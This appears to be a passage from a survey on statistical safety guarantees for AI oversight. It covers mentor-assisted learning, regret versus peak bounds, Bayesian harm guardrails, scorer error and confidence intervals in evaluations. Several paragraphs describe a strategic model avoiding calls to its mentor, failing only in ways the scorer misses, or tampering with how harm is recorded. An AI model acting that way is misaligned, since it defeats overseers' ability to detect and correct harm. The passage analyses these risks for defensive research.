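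Ordinary regret bounds are too weak to rule out serious harm because they let total losses grow with $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. If each of 10,000 rounds carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is 100, which equals $\sqrt{10{,}000}$ and so is within such a bound, but surviving every round is practically impossible. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total extra risk over the whole run to approach zero as $T$ grows.

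Learning by trial and error can't reliably prevent catastrophe, because the learner might have to cause one to find out that an action is dangerous. Plaut and colleagues let the learner ask a mentor, such as a human supervisor, what to do in the current situation. They also assume that advice carries over between similar situations: using the mentor's action from a situation at distance $d$ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most $Ld$, for some constant $L$.

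These assumptions are still not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the learner asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds, its worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches 100%, even when the mentor always acts safely. In their proof, the possible situations form a line divided into many short sections, each with its own safe action. Advice about one section provides no information about another, so the learner has to guess in every section where it has not asked for help.

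For example, suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, $L$ is 1, and the learner asks for help in 1,000 different sections. It guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds, with an average risk of 0.0025% in each. These risks add up to about 11, so the chance of survival is roughly 1 in 80,000.

Help becomes useful when the mentor's behaviour can be learned. A sufficient condition is that the mentor's policy comes from a known family with finite Littlestone dimension, the condition for online learning described earlier. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight on each candidate policy and lowers it when the policy disagrees with the mentor. The algorithm asks for help at random times, and also whenever the current situation is too far from every situation in which the mentor took the action the algorithm is considering. Learning limits the number of mistakes, while asking about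 unfamiliar situations limits the risk from each mistake.

The extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds with a question then both approach zero, but the rates depend heavily on $n$, the number of quantities needed to describe a situation. With constants and logarithms left out, the rates for a million rounds give about 100,000 questions and an extra risk of about 1% when $n = 1$, and about 720,000 questions and an extra risk of about 52% when $n = 10$. Describing what a language model is doing would probably take far more than ten quantities. A strategic model might also avoid calling the mentor, so the overseer would have to run the rule that decides when to call.

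Low regret can hide large failures even when no single failure is final. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, studies a controller that tries to keep a number $x_t$ near zero in the system

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t + w_t .$$

Here $u_t$ is the controller's action, $w_t$ is a disturbance of size at most 1, and $a$ is an unknown constant between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. Ho proves that the best possible guarantee on the peak, the largest size $x_t$ reaches, is $1+\Delta$.

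Ho then constructs a controller with very low regret and no limit on its peak. The controller deliberately disturbs the system, each time more strongly and after a longer gap. If it does this in rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on, a million rounds include only 19 disturbances. Each disturbance causes at most three mistakes (rounds in which $x_t$ is clearly larger than it would be if the controller knew $a$), so total mistakes grow only with $\ln T$.

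The controller with the best possible peak can also have high regret. With $\Delta = 5$, its peak never exceeds 6, but an adversary can hold $x_t$ at 1/6 forever without revealing $a$. If regret measures the total size of $x_t$, it grows by 1/6 per round, because a controller given $a$ would have returned the system to zero. Ho proves these results only for a system with a single number, and the controller with unlimited peaks was deliberately designed to behave badly. Still, that one counterexample shows that a regret bound alone does not limit the peak.

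### Bounding the risk of each action

An overseer could instead estimate the risk of each action before allowing it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this with a collection of theories about how the world works. The overseer gives each theory a prior probability and updates it as data arrive. Each theory implies a probability that a given action will cause harm. Because the overseer doesn't know which theory is true, it uses the highest probability of harm among the theories that are still plausible.

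The overseer decides which theories are plausible by ranking them by their current probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true risk never exceeds the most pessimistic prediction among the kept theories, for any action. The proof uses the same argument as Ville's inequality to show that the true theory's probability is unlikely ever to fall too far, and it does not require independent data.

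Suppose three theories now have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and predict a 0.1%, 2% and 50% chance of harm from an action, respectively. The weighted average is about 0.8%. With $\alpha = 5\%$, the overseer drops the third theory and gets a bound of 2%. But if the true theory started with a prior probability of 10%, a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.5%, so the overseer keeps the third theory and the bound is 50%. A bound this high could lead the overseer to block many harmless actions.

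Bengio and colleagues tested a guardrail in a simulated game in which an agent chooses between ten options and an episode ends in an explosion if the reward is too high. The guardrail rejected almost every action when $\alpha$ was low, but when $\alpha$ was high it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent.

The experiment also shows that the risk limit for each action must depend on the number of actions. Even a guardrail given the true risks allowed many explosions when it accepted any action with a risk of up to 10%. At 10% per action, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions is about 93%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a limit of about 0.2% per action for 25 actions, or about 0.000005% for a million.

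A bound for each action prevents a model's safe record from offsetting a dangerous choice. But the guarantee requires the true theory to be in the collection from the start, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to do the necessary calculations for realistic theories.

### When the scorer is wrong

All of these methods depend on someone recognising harm when it occurs. Suppose the true failure rate is $r$, the scorer misses a share $\beta$ of failures, and it wrongly flags a share $\phi$ of safe outputs. If these errors are random, the expected measured rate is

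$$m = (1-\beta)\,r + \phi\,(1-r), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{m-\phi}{1-\beta-\phi}.$$

If the scorer misses 20% of failures and raises no false alarms, the true failure rate is $m/0.8$, or 1.25 times the measured rate $m$. If it also flags 0.5% of safe outputs, a measured rate of 1% corresponds to a true rate of about 0.63%. False alarms matter most when failures are rare. With a true rate of one in a million, a scorer that flags 0.1% of safe outputs produces about 1,000 false alarms for each real failure, so someone has to check the flagged outputs by hand.

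The correction fails if the scorer's errors are not random, even when the model is not acting strategically. Suppose a model fails on 5% of its answers, and the scorer catches four fifths of those failures. The developer retrains the model until it no longer makes the failures that the scorer catches. The measured rate is then zero, but the true rate is still 1%. The correction multiplies the measured rate by 1.25, so the corrected rate is also zero.

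A strategic model could choose to fail only in ways that the scorer misses. The true failure rate could then be anything from the measured rate to 100%, so no correction factor exists. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful outputs that evade detection.

An agent may also interfere with the scoring. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when the system records harm. The two make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so past data give no reason to prefer either. They suggest counting tampering itself as harm. The cautious overseer could then block the first attempt at tampering, since it is likely to keep both theories until the recording first fails.

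When a better but slower scorer exists, such as a panel of experts, the evaluator can bound the rate of missed failures by having the panel check a random sample of the answers that the ordinary scorer passed. If the panel finds no failures in 3,000 of them, then with 95% confidence at most 0.1% of the passed answers are failures, and the evaluator can add this to the measured rate. Because the sample is random, this works however the model chose its failures. In the retraining example, the panel would find about 30 failures in a sample of this size. But the check provides no protection if the panel misses the same failures as the ordinary scorer.

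### Intervals in published evaluations

Some of the most consequential evaluations have very few trials because each takes a long time. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that models try to attack. The observed success rate is 30%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true success rate were at the lower end, the model would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or more times. If it were at the upper end, the model would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding three times or fewer.

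The interval's implications for safety depend on the claim. Three successes in ten attempts are enough to show that the model can complete the attack, but not that it is better at this than a model that failed all ten. If two equally good models had three successes between them in 20 attempts, ten by each, one particular model would have all three about 11% of the time. If a real attacker could make ten independent attempts, even a 7% success rate would give about a 50% chance of at least one success.

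System cards usually report averages over many more trials, but the number of trials still matters. The 99.79% success rate against prompt injections that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra would fit either of the last two rows below.

| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 successes in 10 attempts | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 3 successes in 10 attempts | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 2 failures in 952 trials | 0.21% | 0.03% to 0.76% |
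| 21 failures in 10,000 trials | 0.21% | 0.13% to 0.32% |

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.1 reports an average of 98.76% ± 0.29%. The margin needs a definition, because it corresponds to about 5,600 independent prompts if it is the half-width of a 95% confidence interval, but about 1,500 if it is a single standard error. In either case, it covers only random variation in the prompts and answers sampled, so it would be the same whether the failures were all trivial or all catastrophic.
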